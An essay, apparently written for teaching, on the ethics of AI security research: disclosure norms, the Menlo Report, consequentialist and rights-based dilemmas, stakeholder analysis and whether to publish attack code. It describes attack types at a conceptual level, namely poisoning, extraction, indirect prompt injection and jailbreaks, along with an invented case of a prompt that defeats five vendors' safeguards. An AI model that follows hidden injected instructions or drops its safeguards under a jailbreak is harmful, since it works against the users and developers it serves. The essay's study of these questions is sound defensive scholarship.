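# The ethics of AI security research: fairness, accountability, transparency and the risks of publishing attacks

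## What AI security research is and why it raises ethical questions

AI security research is the study of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and the use of AI to find weaknesses in other systems. An attack is a method that makes a system do something its owner or users need to prevent. Researchers in universities, AI companies, security firms and government institutes look for attacks, hoping to find them before criminals do, and many publish their results.

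Most of the ethical difficulty comes from publication. A published description of an attack helps the company responsible repair its system, helps users protect themselves and gives other researchers something to build on, but attackers can read and use it too. Knowledge that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends is usually called dual use. Research can also cause harm before publication, for example when a test disrupts a running service or exposes real people's data.

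### Attacks on AI, and AI as a tool for finding weaknesses

AI models learn their behaviour from data, which exposes them to attacks that ordinary software does not face. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts these attacks partly by the attacker's goal. In an evasion attack, someone alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. Altered images have led vision systems to read stop signs as speed limit signs and made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the data from which the model learns, so that it later fails in general or only on inputs the attacker chooses. In an extraction attack, someone queries a trained model to recover private training data, such as medical records, or to learn enough about the model to copy it.

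Language models, the kind behind chatbots, have introduced two more kinds of attack. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a document, and a model that reads it for a user may follow them as though the user had given them. This matters more as companies let models browse the web, run commands and open internal files. Jailbreaks are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and get it to give help that its developer wanted it to refuse. The attacker in a jailbreak is usually the user, and someone else is harmed.

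Defences against these attacks are not guaranteed to work. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. As Vassilev and colleagues point out, nobody has such proofs for the learning algorithms in wide use, and theorists have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Developers adopt a defence because it seems to work, and the next attack may break it. A researcher who reports an attack on a model therefore can't assume that a lasting fix will follow.

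AI security research also covers the use of AI to search ordinary software and cryptography for weaknesses. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed automated hacking of existing software alongside attacks on AI systems themselves. A programmer usually knows how to correct a software bug once somebody points it out, whereas a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm may force a change in every product that relies on it. As with attacks on AI systems, researchers have to decide what to reveal about the weakness, but they also have to decide what to reveal about the AI method that found it, because that method may find others.

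### Vulnerabilities, flaws and exploits

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attack can use, and an exploit is a working implementation of an attack on a particular vulnerability. Schneier (2001) explained in the computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that working out how to use a vulnerability takes expertise, but once somebody has written a tool to do it, anyone can run the tool and copy it for free. Two papers on the same discovery can therefore carry very different risks if only one includes the tool.

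For AI models, the field also needs a broader term than "vulnerability". A flaw is any condition that lets an AI system break a safety, security or other policy, with or without an attacker. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting system, uses a similar definition. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) shows why security vocabulary alone is not enough. Suppose an auditor confirms that a model treats demographic groups alike, and someone later finds it biased against a group the auditor never examined. Nobody has attacked the model, so the standard definition of a vulnerability doesn't fit, but members of that group need to know and the company deserves a chance to fix the problem.

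The broader term makes it harder to decide what to report, because all models make mistakes. A single email that gets past a spam filter doesn't reveal much, but an easy method for getting any email past it is worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues accept that somebody has to judge each case that falls between these two.

### The parties and their choices

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University is the oldest organisation that passes reports between the people who find vulnerabilities and the companies that can act on them. CERT/CC's *Roles in Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* distinguishes the finder, who discovers the vulnerability, from the reporter, who notifies the vendor, though they are often the same person. The vendor is the company or project that makes the affected system and could repair it. A deployer, such as a hospital that runs the vendor's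 product, has to install the repair, and a coordinator helps the others work together.

AI security research affects people beyond those directly involved in it. Users depend on the systems being studied, and third parties may be affected without ever touching them, such as a patient whose record was in the training data or a pedestrian in front of a car whose AI system has been fooled. Attackers read the published papers too. Governments run vulnerable systems and write the rules for researchers, and some also exploit vulnerabilities for national security. Everyone the research or its publication can help or harm is a stakeholder, and the Menlo Report, a 2012 ethics guide for computing research, observed that stakeholders' priorities often differ. Researchers have their own interests as well, since a striking attack brings publications, publicity and sometimes customers.

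What can a finder do? CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* sets out a range:

- No disclosure: the finder keeps everything private, sometimes because a contract requires it.
- Limited disclosure: the finder announces the vulnerability but holds back the exploit or other technical details, to slow attackers down while a repair reaches users.
- Coordinated disclosure: the finder tells the vendor privately first, and publication follows a repair or an agreed deadline.
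- Full disclosure: the finder publishes at once, without first giving the vendor time to repair.

Withholding means keeping some or all of a finding private with no set date for publication. Another option is managed access, in which only applicants who pass a check see the sensitive details. CERT/CC considers coordinated disclosure the best balance, arguing that the public deserves to know about defects in the products it uses but that hasty publication exposes it to attack. CERT/CC coordinates disclosures itself, but many vendors and researchers share its view.

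Hackers classify conduct by hat colour. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, describe the white-hat hacker as typically a professional whom a company hires to improve its security, and the black-hat hacker as a criminal. A grey-hat hacker enters other people's systems without permission but means to make them safer. Much research on the security of language models, they argue, resembles grey-hat work because no organisation has asked for it and the researchers do not answer directly to the people whom a security failure would hurt most. The comparison fits the researchers' lack of authorisation better than their conduct, since someone who tests a downloaded model on a private computer has not broken into anyone's system. Good intentions do not settle whether the work is ethical, because the hat labels did not specify whose security was at issue,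 or against what, as Goerzen and Coleman note of the hackers of the 1990s in *Wearing Many Hats*.

### From full disclosure to coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure became the norm in software only after a long dispute. In the early years of computer networks, people who found vulnerabilities reported them privately to the vendor. After 1988 they could also report them to CERT, which checked the report, alerted the vendor and published the details once a fix existed. Schneier complained that this gave vendors no reason to hurry. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish, and many vulnerabilities went unfixed for years.

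In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post a vulnerability without waiting for an intermediary to remove details. It became a centre of the full disclosure movement. *From subversives to CEOs*, a shorter version of Goerzen and Coleman's history, reports that supporters thought administrators could now check their own systems for weaknesses the underground already knew about. Opponents thought that the list armed attackers and that pressing vendors this way came close to extortion.

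The argument intensified in 2001, after a series of worms, programs that spread themselves from computer to computer. Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's security response centre, partly blamed researchers in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. He pointed out that all five worms used vulnerabilities for which step-by-step instructions were already public, and that some reused the published code and even the file names. He added that administrators do not need to know how a vulnerability works to install a repair. Schneier replied the next month that the researcher who publishes a weakness is not always the first to find it, and that without publicity vendors would go back to denying and ignoring problems.

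The copied file names are good evidence that the worms' authors used published material, but they don't show how many worms would have appeared anyway. By Culp's own account, vendors had released repairs well in advance, in some cases as much as a year, but few people had installed them. Schneier's main evidence, that vendors had begun to fix things quickly, was an experienced observer's judgement rather than a count. Culp and Schneier also agreed more than their language suggests. Both wanted researchers to warn the vendor first, and Schneier thought it irresponsible, possibly criminal, to hand out easy-to-use exploits. They disagreed about demonstration code, which Schneier considered the only way to make a reluctant vendor take notice.

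For some years people called the middle way "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) dropped the term, citing an endless debate that got in the way of protecting customers, and described responsibility as shared between finders and vendors. The substance changed little. Finders would still report privately and give the vendor time to test a fix, though earlier publication was acceptable if attacks were already under way. Microsoft also maintained that exploitation becomes much more likely once details are public, citing ten years of experience but no figures.

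In a report that grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, Brundage and colleagues left open whether the norm would carry over to AI. They asked whom someone who finds a flaw should notify, and how long before publication. They also asked whether everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private reports unnecessary, and what would count as a patch. Cattell and colleagues answer that fixing a flaw may mean retraining the model, changing its design or redefining its purpose, and that outsiders often cannot tell which version of a hosted model they are using.

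Brundage and colleagues described openness as a spectrum, from a vague description of a result to a trained model released with source code and tutorials. The less a researcher shares, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the work, which hinders both malicious users and honest researchers. They also warned that companies might use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and asked anyone who restricts publication to explain their reasons publicly.

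The matter remains unsettled in practice. Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024, and found that their authors had not widely adopted coordinated disclosure. The sample came from language-processing venues, where coordinated disclosure was not an established custom, so it may not reflect what security specialists do.

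### Transparency, accountability and fairness in research

Writers on AI ethics mostly apply the terms fairness, accountability and transparency to models and the companies that run them. When applied to research, the terms concern the people who study the models and what they do with their findings.

Transparency in research means giving others the information they need to check a claim, protect themselves or judge conduct. A transparent model is one whose purpose, limits and workings outsiders can examine, for instance through a model card, a standard document that states its intended uses. A team can be fully transparent about its study of a model even if the company that made the model is secretive. Transparency also doesn't require giving everyone the same details. Users need to know which products have the problem and what to do about it, while a scientist who wants to check the claim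 needs far more. Schneier describes how the researcher Niels Ferguson found a weakness in an Intel system for protecting digital video but withheld it for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the finding as theoretical, and without the details, prospective buyers could only guess whom to trust.

Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. For a model, the question is usually who answers for its decisions, such as wrongly rejecting a job applicant. For research, it is who can hold the researcher accountable, and Lent and colleagues find that researchers are not directly accountable to the people at risk. An ethics review board, the body that approves research at a university or company, usually considers only research on human subjects. Vendors should also have to explain how they handled a warning, and full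 disclosure was partly a rough way of forcing them to do so.

Fairness in research is a justifiable distribution of its risks, burdens and benefits among those it affects. A model is commonly called fair if it does not treat some groups worse than others. Research on such a model could still be unfair, for example if only rich customers heard about an attack in time to protect themselves. CERT did something similar in 2001, when it delayed public announcements to give vendors time to respond but told its paying subscribers at once. Schneier saw problems with creating such a group of insiders.

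### An invented case

Suppose a university team discovers a kind of prompt that defeats the safeguards of models from five companies. Four of the companies run their models on their own servers. The fifth has released an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so nobody can recall the copies. The team tries every defence it knows, and none works. Companies that receive such a report do not by default pass it on, according to Longpre and colleagues, so the first practical obstacle is that the team must notify each company itself.

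If the team publishes everything, other scientists can check the result and every business that uses the models learns of the danger. Fraudsters learn of it too, and their victims never agreed to bear that risk for the sake of openness. If the team reports privately and sets a deadline, this can press the companies to look for a fix but doesn't guarantee they will find one. If the attack still works when the deadline expires, the team must either publish it anyway or let the date pass. If it lets the date pass, the companies can keep advertising their safeguards, and nobody outside can hold them to account.

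Warning people privately also favours some over others. The four companies with their own servers can at least watch for the prompts and block accounts. A small clinic that runs a downloaded copy of the fifth model may have no one to do this, and may never hear of the problem. There are too many such users for the team to warn them all and still keep the attack secret.

The team could publish that the flaw exists and what it does, but leave out the method. Careful users would then have some warning. But the companies might dismiss the finding as theoretical, as Intel did. The team might then have to publish the method to convince the public otherwise.

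## Judging research by its consequences, by rights and by stakeholders

The university team in the invented case will leave somebody worse off whatever it decides to publish. Security researchers take most of their methods for making such choices from medical ethics and moral philosophy, and conferences have recently turned some of these methods into a procedure that authors must follow.

### The Menlo Report's four principles

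Dittrich and Kenneally (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, adapted an older guide to research on people, the Belmont Report of 1979, for research on computers and networks. They led a working group that the US Department of Homeland Security funded. The group kept Belmont's three principles and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It also widened the range of people whom the principles protect. Many computer scientists had assumed that a study of machines has no human subjects and so raises no ethical questions. Dittrich and Kenneally ask instead whether a study could harm people, as an experiment on implanted medical devices could even if no patient takes part. For a security study, the principles require the following:

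- Respect for persons: people take part voluntarily, after the researcher has explained the risks, and consent to one study does not carry over to another. Researchers also owe respect to people who are not subjects but whom the study affects, and protection to those who cannot decide for themselves.
- Beneficence: researchers assess the probable harms and benefits for everyone affected, reduce the harms, and plan in advance what they will do if something goes wrong. They weigh risks to individuals against benefits to society, and their own benefit doesn't count.
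- Justice: researchers spread the burdens and benefits of the work fairly. They do not single out a group by religion, health or technical skill, say, unless the research question calls for it, or study people merely because they are easy to reach.
- Respect for law and public interest: researchers find out which laws and contracts apply, are open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. Where laws conflict with each other or with the public interest, researchers need a defensible reason for their choice and must accept the consequences.

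Security researchers often cannot obtain consent. For example, they cannot ask the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers for permission to study the criminal network that controls the machines. US rules let an ethics review board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm anyone's rights or welfare, the study would be impractical without it, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. Because of the minimal-risk condition, the riskiest studies are the hardest to carry out without consent.

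Several of the principles apply to publication. Beneficence requires researchers to consider how criminals might use their results. Dittrich and Kenneally also treat disclosing a vulnerability as a question of justice, because developers may bear the burden while attackers, who often act faster, benefit first. They want researchers to be transparent by making their data and results available, but only under controls that reflect the balance of harm and benefit.

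*The Menlo Report* does not rank its four principles, so it offers no rule for choosing between them if, for example, respect for persons favours telling people about a danger and beneficence favours silence. It also has no legal force. The department published a draft in December 2011 and invited comments. EPIC (2012), a US privacy organisation, urged the department to follow existing privacy laws rather than adopt principles that nobody could enforce and that gave individuals few rights. Dittrich and Kenneally issued a revised version in August 2012, which still left enforcement to others.

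The department has since marked the report as archived and has not replaced it, according to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*. This has changed little so far, because the report never claimed to represent the department's official policy and conferences still recommend it. But the report, which is the field's standard reference, dates from 2012, years before the public began using chatbots, and no official body is updating it.

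### Consequences and rights

A conflict between principles often reflects a deeper disagreement about what makes an action right. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) set out to make that disagreement visible in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*. Kohno and Acar, security researchers who wrote the paper with Loh, a philosopher, had repeatedly seen conference reviewers argue over whether a submission was ethical without realising that they were applying different standards.

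Their model was the trolley problem, a thought experiment from philosophy. A runaway trolley is heading for five people tied to the track, and an operator can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. Someone who counts deaths will probably divert it, but someone who believes that killing an innocent person is always wrong will not.

The first of these people reasons as a consequentialist, holding that an action is right if no alternative has better consequences. Kohno and colleagues use the best-known version, utilitarianism, which measures consequences by people's well-being. Utilitarians variously define well-being as happiness, living according to one's own preferences, or a list of goods such as health, wealth and safety. These definitions can conflict. For example, many people prefer short passwords, which make them less safe.

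The person who refuses to divert the trolley reasons as a deontologist, starting from duties and their corresponding rights. Kohno and colleagues follow Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat another person merely as a means to an end. Kant also cared about motives, so on this view a researcher who completes an ethics review only because the university demands it has not acted morally.

The two approaches can also lead to different judgments of research that risks harm but causes none. In one of the scenarios, researchers scan the internet because they think the results will help get their paper accepted. They know the scan might crash some machines, but none crash. A consequentialist who considers only actual outcomes has nothing to object to, but one who considers probable outcomes may condemn the scan. A deontologist would object to the researchers' motive.

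Kohno and colleagues wrote dozens of scenarios and kept three as their main dilemmas. Each offers exactly two options, is set before anyone has done anything wrong, and has a clear answer under each approach. To do this, they removed most of the uncertainty found in real cases, treated rights as absolute, and judged single actions rather than general rules.

### Leaked data from a hiring system

A company uses AI to match job applicants with employers, and the public suspects the system of racial and gender bias. Thieves steal the model and all past applications and matches, and post them online. A research group obtains a copy. Many applicants then ask for the data to be deleted everywhere, and all the public copies disappear. Should the group study its copy to find out whether the system is biased and whether attackers could manipulate it?

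The argument from consequences starts from the benefit of finding a suitable job. If the study exposes bias and leads to a fix, future applicants will benefit, and Kohno and colleagues expect about a hundred times as many people to use the system in future. The theft has already harmed the past applicants, and the group will publish nothing that identifies them. In the scenario, nobody loses a desired job when the bias is removed. Studying the data goes against the wishes of the people in it and may distress them, but far more people gain, so on this argument the group should study it.

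According to the argument from rights, the group should leave the data alone, because private data remain private after a theft. The applicants have also said explicitly that they do not want their data used. The group would have to override their wishes and keep its copy even after publication, in case the company disputed the findings. Future applicants have a right to fair treatment, but using the victims' data against their will to protect that right would treat the victims merely as a means. Asking the victims for consent would not help, since the group would have to search the stolen files for their contact details.

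Both sides can accept every fact in the case. They disagree over whether a gain for some people can make up for a wrong done to others. The consequentialist argument also has its own weakness, which is that the harm is not entirely in the past. Even after the public copies are gone, the data could leak again from the group's copy.

### A reviewer's promise

A company employee serves on a conference's programme committee, the panel that decides which papers to accept. One submission describes a very serious vulnerability in the company's product. The company doesn't know about it yet, and fixing it will take a long time. Every committee member has promised to keep submissions confidential, and the company's leadership agreed to this when it let the employee join. May the employee warn the company?

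Judging by consequences, the employee should speak up. The authors may lose control over when they disclose, and their careers may suffer if they can no longer publish, but silence leaves millions of users exposed to serious harm for longer.

Under duty-based ethics, the employee should keep quiet. The authors submitted their work in confidence, and the employee and the company both accepted those terms. Kant's test is whether everyone could act on the same principle. If reviewers broke confidentiality whenever they thought the reason was important enough, nobody could rely on the promise and peer review would collapse.

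The two answers differ on whether a promise still binds when breaking it would protect many people. They would be closer if the consequentialist judged rules instead of single actions. A rule that let reviewers leak submissions might discourage researchers from submitting vulnerabilities, which could leave users worse off in the long run. Kohno and colleagues describe this form of consequentialism but set it aside.

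In practice, the employee could take the problem to the conference's chairs, who could ask the authors to notify the company at once. But the authors might feel that they couldn't refuse while their paper was under review. Kohno and colleagues also ask whether it is fair for a company and its customers to get an early warning only because one of its employees sits on the committee. A conference can prevent much of the difficulty by expecting authors to report vulnerabilities before they submit, as USENIX now does for its Security Symposium, one of the field's four leading conferences.

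### A flaw in an implant that nobody can repair

In a hypothetical case, researchers find a vulnerability in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can update the software, but doctors are still giving the device to new patients, whose lives it extends by ten years. No attacker will ever use the vulnerability, even if everyone knows about it, and other researchers would learn nothing from its publication. The researchers can tell everyone or no one, because a warning to doctors alone would eventually leak.

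A consequentialist would conclude that the researchers should say nothing, because telling patients about the attack would only do harm. Some patients would live in fear of an attack that will never come, and others would refuse the implant or have it removed and lose ten years of life. Kohno and colleagues also assume that most patients would prefer not to know.

A deontologist starts from the patients' right to make an informed decision about what is in their bodies. On this view, that right doesn't depend on whether patients will use the information well or whether most of them want it, so the researchers should disclose the vulnerability. The disagreement is about whether patients have a right to information that can only harm them.

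The stipulation that no attack will occur matters a lot. With a real chance of attack, a consequentialist would have to estimate how much disclosure raises that chance and compare the resulting injuries with the benefits. A deontologist would also have to consider the rights of patients who were attacked because of the disclosure. Kohno co-authored a 2008 study of vulnerabilities in a real implant. The 2023 paper notes that in practice a regulator might take over the decision and work with doctors on a less alarming warning.

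### Whether such a method can justify anything

Kohno and colleagues concede that, in dilemmas like these three, someone could choose an outcome first and then pick the framework that justifies it. A team could argue from benefits if it wants to publish, or from a right it should protect if it doesn't, which invites the objection that a method supporting opposite answers can't guide anyone. Kohno and colleagues reject choosing a framework this way. They say researchers should do the analysis before they decide, declare what they stand to gain, and accept that the answer may be not to do the research. Researchers should also work through more than one framework and publish their reasoning, including the arguments against what they did. Lent and colleagues, who apply the same dilemmas to the security of language models, likewise deny that working through them encourages moral relativism.

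Researchers cannot justify just anything by choosing between consequences and rights. Kohno and colleagues designed their dilemmas to make the two approaches conflict, and set aside many scenarios in which they agreed. For an ordinary vulnerability, both approaches imply that researchers should tell the manufacturer before the public. The answer is less obvious if the manufacturer would sue to stop publication and never repair the product, since a private warning would then silence the researchers and leave users exposed. Whether a manufacturer would do this is a question of fact that people who disagree can investigate. Even in the hiring case, both approaches rule out publishing the applicants' names, which would violate their privacy and do nothing to help measure bias.

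The reply is weaker where it depends on researchers' impartiality. Dittrich, Bailey and Kenneally observe in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, the companion to the Menlo Report, that researchers compete to publish, win tenure and deliver on grants, and that these incentives can conflict with ethics. A researcher whose career depends on a paper is poorly placed to judge it impartially. Publishing both analyses lets others check them, but Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that security papers seldom discuss how their authors balanced harms against benefits.

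The method also does not settle disagreements. In a shorter article introducing their paper, Kohno and colleagues explain that they did not aim to define right and wrong or to argue for one approach. Two reviewers who fully understand each other may still disagree about the hiring data, and the committee will have to decide whether to accept the paper.

### Stakeholder analysis

Real cases are also less certain than the invented ones, because researchers rarely know whether attackers have already found a vulnerability or would bother to use it. Kohno and colleagues leave open how to reason under this uncertainty, but they suggest that researchers start by listing everyone a decision could affect and what each of them has at stake. Researchers would then write down each option's benefits and harms, and the rights it would uphold or violate, both with and without an attacker.

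USENIX has made a similar procedure its default. Its 2025 guidelines encouraged authors to consider every stakeholder but let them follow other procedures. For the 2026 symposium, authors must complete a stakeholder analysis or justify an alternative, and present it in an appendix of up to one page. The analysis has five parts:

1. List everyone whom the research may affect, including companies, society at large and the researchers themselves.
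2. State how the study affected each of them, and how publication may affect them now and later. Effects include tangible harms, such as financial loss, and violations of rights that leave no tangible damage.
3. Name the ethical principles applied to each stakeholder, with the Menlo Report's four as a starting point.
4. Describe what the team did to reduce the harms, and which harms remain.
5. Justify the decision to do the research and, separately, the decision to publish it.

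If different principles lead to different decisions, authors have to explain their choice. They can't justify it just by citing an earlier paper that used the same method, because the benefits may have been greater when the results were new. Approval from an ethics review board is not enough either, since USENIX doesn't expect such boards to know security research well. Authors and reviewers must also accept that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research, or not to publish it.

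*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers help with identifying stakeholders, which is harder than it looks. It separates direct stakeholders, who take part in the research or whose systems and data the research uses, from indirect ones, whom its consequences may affect later. Davis and colleagues work through four studies from their own laboratory, one of which produced a tool for finding vulnerabilities in the networking software of small embedded devices. The software's maintainers were direct stakeholders, and owners of products containing it were indirect ones. They also note that attackers could use the tool on software that the study had never examined.

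For that same study, the guide's text lists attackers as direct stakeholders, but its summary table lists them as indirect ones. The label probably matters less than the effect that the researchers write down beside it. The Menlo Report includes attackers as stakeholders so that researchers will think about how attackers might misuse the results, not so that researchers will serve their interests.

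Davis and colleagues support ethics requirements but worry about a chilling effect. Security research often aims to thwart somebody, so a simple rule against causing harm doesn't fit it, and criminals and hostile states follow no such rule. If reviewers give too much weight to far-fetched harms, defenders may fall behind. Davis and colleagues present this as a warning and cite no project that an ethics rule has stopped. They ask reviewers to focus on realistic harms to real people, and a well-made list of stakeholders should make this easier.

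### A chatbot that repeats private data

Lent and colleagues count the recovery of private data from models among the harms that research on language models has to consider. In an invented example, a team suspects that an extraction attack on a commercial chatbot would yield names, telephone numbers and medical details, and wants to measure how much an attacker could get. The team's list of stakeholders might begin like this:

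| Stakeholder | Effect of the study | Effect of publication |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data | The team sees and stores their details without consent | A repair would protect them; without one, attackers may extract more |
| The vendor | It pays for the queries and may have to investigate them | It learns of the flaw or faces pressure to repair it, and may lose customers |
| Other users of the chatbot | Heavy querying could slow the service | They can decide whether to trust it with their own information |
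| Other vendors, and people in their data | None | Attackers may try the same method on their models |
| The research team | It may break the terms of service and read distressing material | It gains credit and may face legal threats |
| Attackers | None | They learn that extraction works, and perhaps how |

Respect for persons is the hardest principle to satisfy. Many of the people in the data have never used the chatbot, and the team can't ask for their consent without first extracting their details. Beneficence favours a study large enough to show the vendor that the problem is serious, but no larger. Justice means that the team should not seek out hospital patients' records just because they would make a striking example. The fourth principle requires the team to check privacy law and the vendor's terms of service. USENIX accepts that researchers may sometimes have good reason to break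 such terms, provided they have weighed the risks.

Several precautions would reduce the harm. The team could develop its method on its own model, trained on made-up records, and query the live chatbot only a few times to confirm the result. Software could count the personal details so that nobody has to read them. USENIX also expects teams to look after their members and to let the most junior ones decide what they are willing to do. The team should report the flaw to the vendor as soon as it confirms it, and leave real people's details out of the paper. Some harm would remain. Somebody could steal the extracted text if the team keeps it, but without it the team may be unable to answer a vendor that disputes the finding.

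Doing the research is easier to defend here than in the hiring dilemma. The team invades the privacy of people whom the chatbot already puts at risk and who would themselves benefit from a repair. The team is therefore not using them only for the sake of others, though it still acts without their permission. If a model trained on made-up records would convince the vendor, the team has no good reason to access real ones.

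Whether to publish depends partly on whether the vendor has fixed the problem. If it has, both approaches support publishing at least the problem's existence and scale, provided that the method doesn't endanger people in other vendors' data. If it hasn't, a consequentialist would want to know how likely attackers are to find the method on their own. A deontologist would face a conflict between people's right to know that the chatbot can reveal their details and their right not to have more strangers extract them. A warning that leaves out the method would partly satisfy both rights, and the team would have to explain in its appendix why it had revealed that much and no more.

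## Why researchers publish attacks

Researchers who publish an attack usually give one or more of four reasons: other scientists can check the result, vendors fix their products faster when they expect publication, users have a right to know what they are exposed to, and secrecy is poor protection. Each is a reason to publish something, but they justify different amounts of detail, and only some justify publishing a working exploit.

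### Checking attacks and defences

Nobody can prove that the common defences for AI models work, so researchers test them by attacking them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences against adversarial examples, the altered inputs used in evasion attacks. All thirteen had passed peer review at leading machine learning conferences, and almost all of their inventors had tested them with adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues still got past every one and found that most added no protection.

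Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried. The inventors had often reused an attack that beat some earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspected this was partly because earlier attack papers typically showed only the final, successful attack and not how anyone had arrived at it. Their own paper therefore describes each attempt, starting from their first reading of the defence. If they are right, inventors will not learn how to test a defence from a paper that reports only that one fails.

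The study relied on source code that the inventors of all thirteen defences had published or supplied on request. Before submitting the paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors and offered code or altered inputs so they could verify the attacks. One team did not reply, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues then released the code for every attack.

The researchers picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the study doesn't show what share of published defences fail. The case was also ethically easy, since a broken prototype from a conference paper endangers far fewer people than a broken product. Qualified peer reviewers had already checked and accepted these defences. Other people found the failures later, and the inventors could not have named them in advance. This answers a critic who could argue that checking a result takes only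 a few qualified people rather than the whole public.

Claimed attacks need checking too, and AI has made this more work. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how the security company VulnCheck reviews exploits that people post online. By mid-August 2026 it had reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. Fake exploits written by AI now commonly appear when a vulnerability is in the news, and VulnCheck most often rejects a posting because it contains no exploit code. VulnCheck sells the results of these reviews, so it gains if the problem looks serious, but it is easy to check whether a posting contains code. Defenders who can't run an attack may now spend days on a fake one written by AI.

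### Whether a paper should appear without its code

Researchers disagree about whether to publish attack code. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed fifteen prototypes that use language models to break into computer systems and found that ten had public source code. One group built agents that could hack websites and withheld the code, judging that the potential downsides of release outweighed the benefits. Another group released everything, arguing that nobody can reproduce work whose details are kept secret.

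Happe and Cito lean towards publishing attack tools, because professional testers have long shared general ones openly. If a tool finds a vulnerability in somebody's product, however, they want the researchers to report it privately. They accept that an autonomous tool can do more damage, but would address this with safeguards, such as requiring a person to approve dangerous steps. They are not neutral, since three of the papers they reviewed are their own, and all three came with code. Requiring approval also protects only against accidents, because a criminal who has the source code can delete that step.

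Researchers defended three of the fifteen prototypes as too weak for real use. That defence does not hold for long, because anyone can connect an old tool to a newer model. Happe and Cito also found ethics statements that did not match the results. One paper reported that its system had fully succeeded in five of ten test networks, some modelled on real attacks, but its ethics section said that the tool could do only limited harm because it had few exploits.

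By default, authors submitting to the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium must share the data, programs and source code needed to evaluate their paper, and list them in an appendix on open science. Reviewers use this material to judge the paper, and a committee later checks that it is still publicly available. Authors can ask the committee to test whether the code works and reproduces the results. USENIX also invites replication papers, including studies of why a result fails to replicate, which gives researchers a career reason to check each other's work.

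USENIX lets authors withhold material if they explain why. It accepts licensing restrictions, the protection of people in a study, and the need to stop others using an attack before defences are deployed. The last reason suits an ordinary software vulnerability, which will be fixed, after which authors can release the code. But it could apply indefinitely to an attack on AI models that nobody knows how to stop, and the policy sets no date for reviewing the decision. USENIX is also unclear about whether authors can show code to reviewers without making it public, which would be a useful compromise. Its summary of the rules allows for code that authors cannot release after publication, but under the detailed policy, a paper is accepted only if its authors keep public everything they supplied at submission.

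How much withholding code weakens a paper depends on what the paper claims. If it claims that one product has a vulnerability, the vendor or an independent tester can confirm that for readers. A claim that a method works across many models, or beats earlier methods, is much harder to accept on someone's word, but releasing the code for such a method would also help attackers the most. A paper of that kind can reasonably be published without code if a named outsider has run the attack and reported the results, since readers would otherwise have only the researchers' word.

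### Pressure on vendors

A vendor pays to fix a vulnerability in its product, but its customers suffer most of the harm from an attack. If only the vendor and the person who found the vulnerability know about it, the vendor has little reason to fix it quickly. Once it is published, customers can complain or leave. Schneier argued in 2001, from long experience, that this pressure had made vendors fix vulnerabilities faster, and economists later tried to measure the effect.

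*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly vendors released patches before and after vulnerabilities became public. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies that keep their code private. The journal version is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010).

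Patch times under public and private disclosure are hard to compare because finders choose which vulnerabilities to publish. The Shape of Code blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed the 2001–2003 data. In the raw figures, vendors patched vulnerabilities that only they knew about sooner than public ones. The blogger thought this was because people tend to keep the most dangerous vulnerabilities private and vendors deal with those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer in an updated model.

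That conclusion looks like a misreading. The blogger used a Cox regression, which estimates the rate at which patches appear, so a positive figure for private disclosure means patches appear sooner. The same regression gives positive figures for severe vulnerabilities and open-source projects, which Arora and colleagues had found were patched faster. Read this way, the reanalysis mostly agrees with the raw figures and shows no general advantage for publication, although the estimate for 2003 favours it. The model also explains little of the variation in patching times.

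The best-known measurement of vendor pressure comes from software more than twenty years old, and adjusting the same data differently can reverse the result. It is still plausible that publicity makes a reluctant vendor act faster, but the 29-day figure is weak support for any particular deadline.

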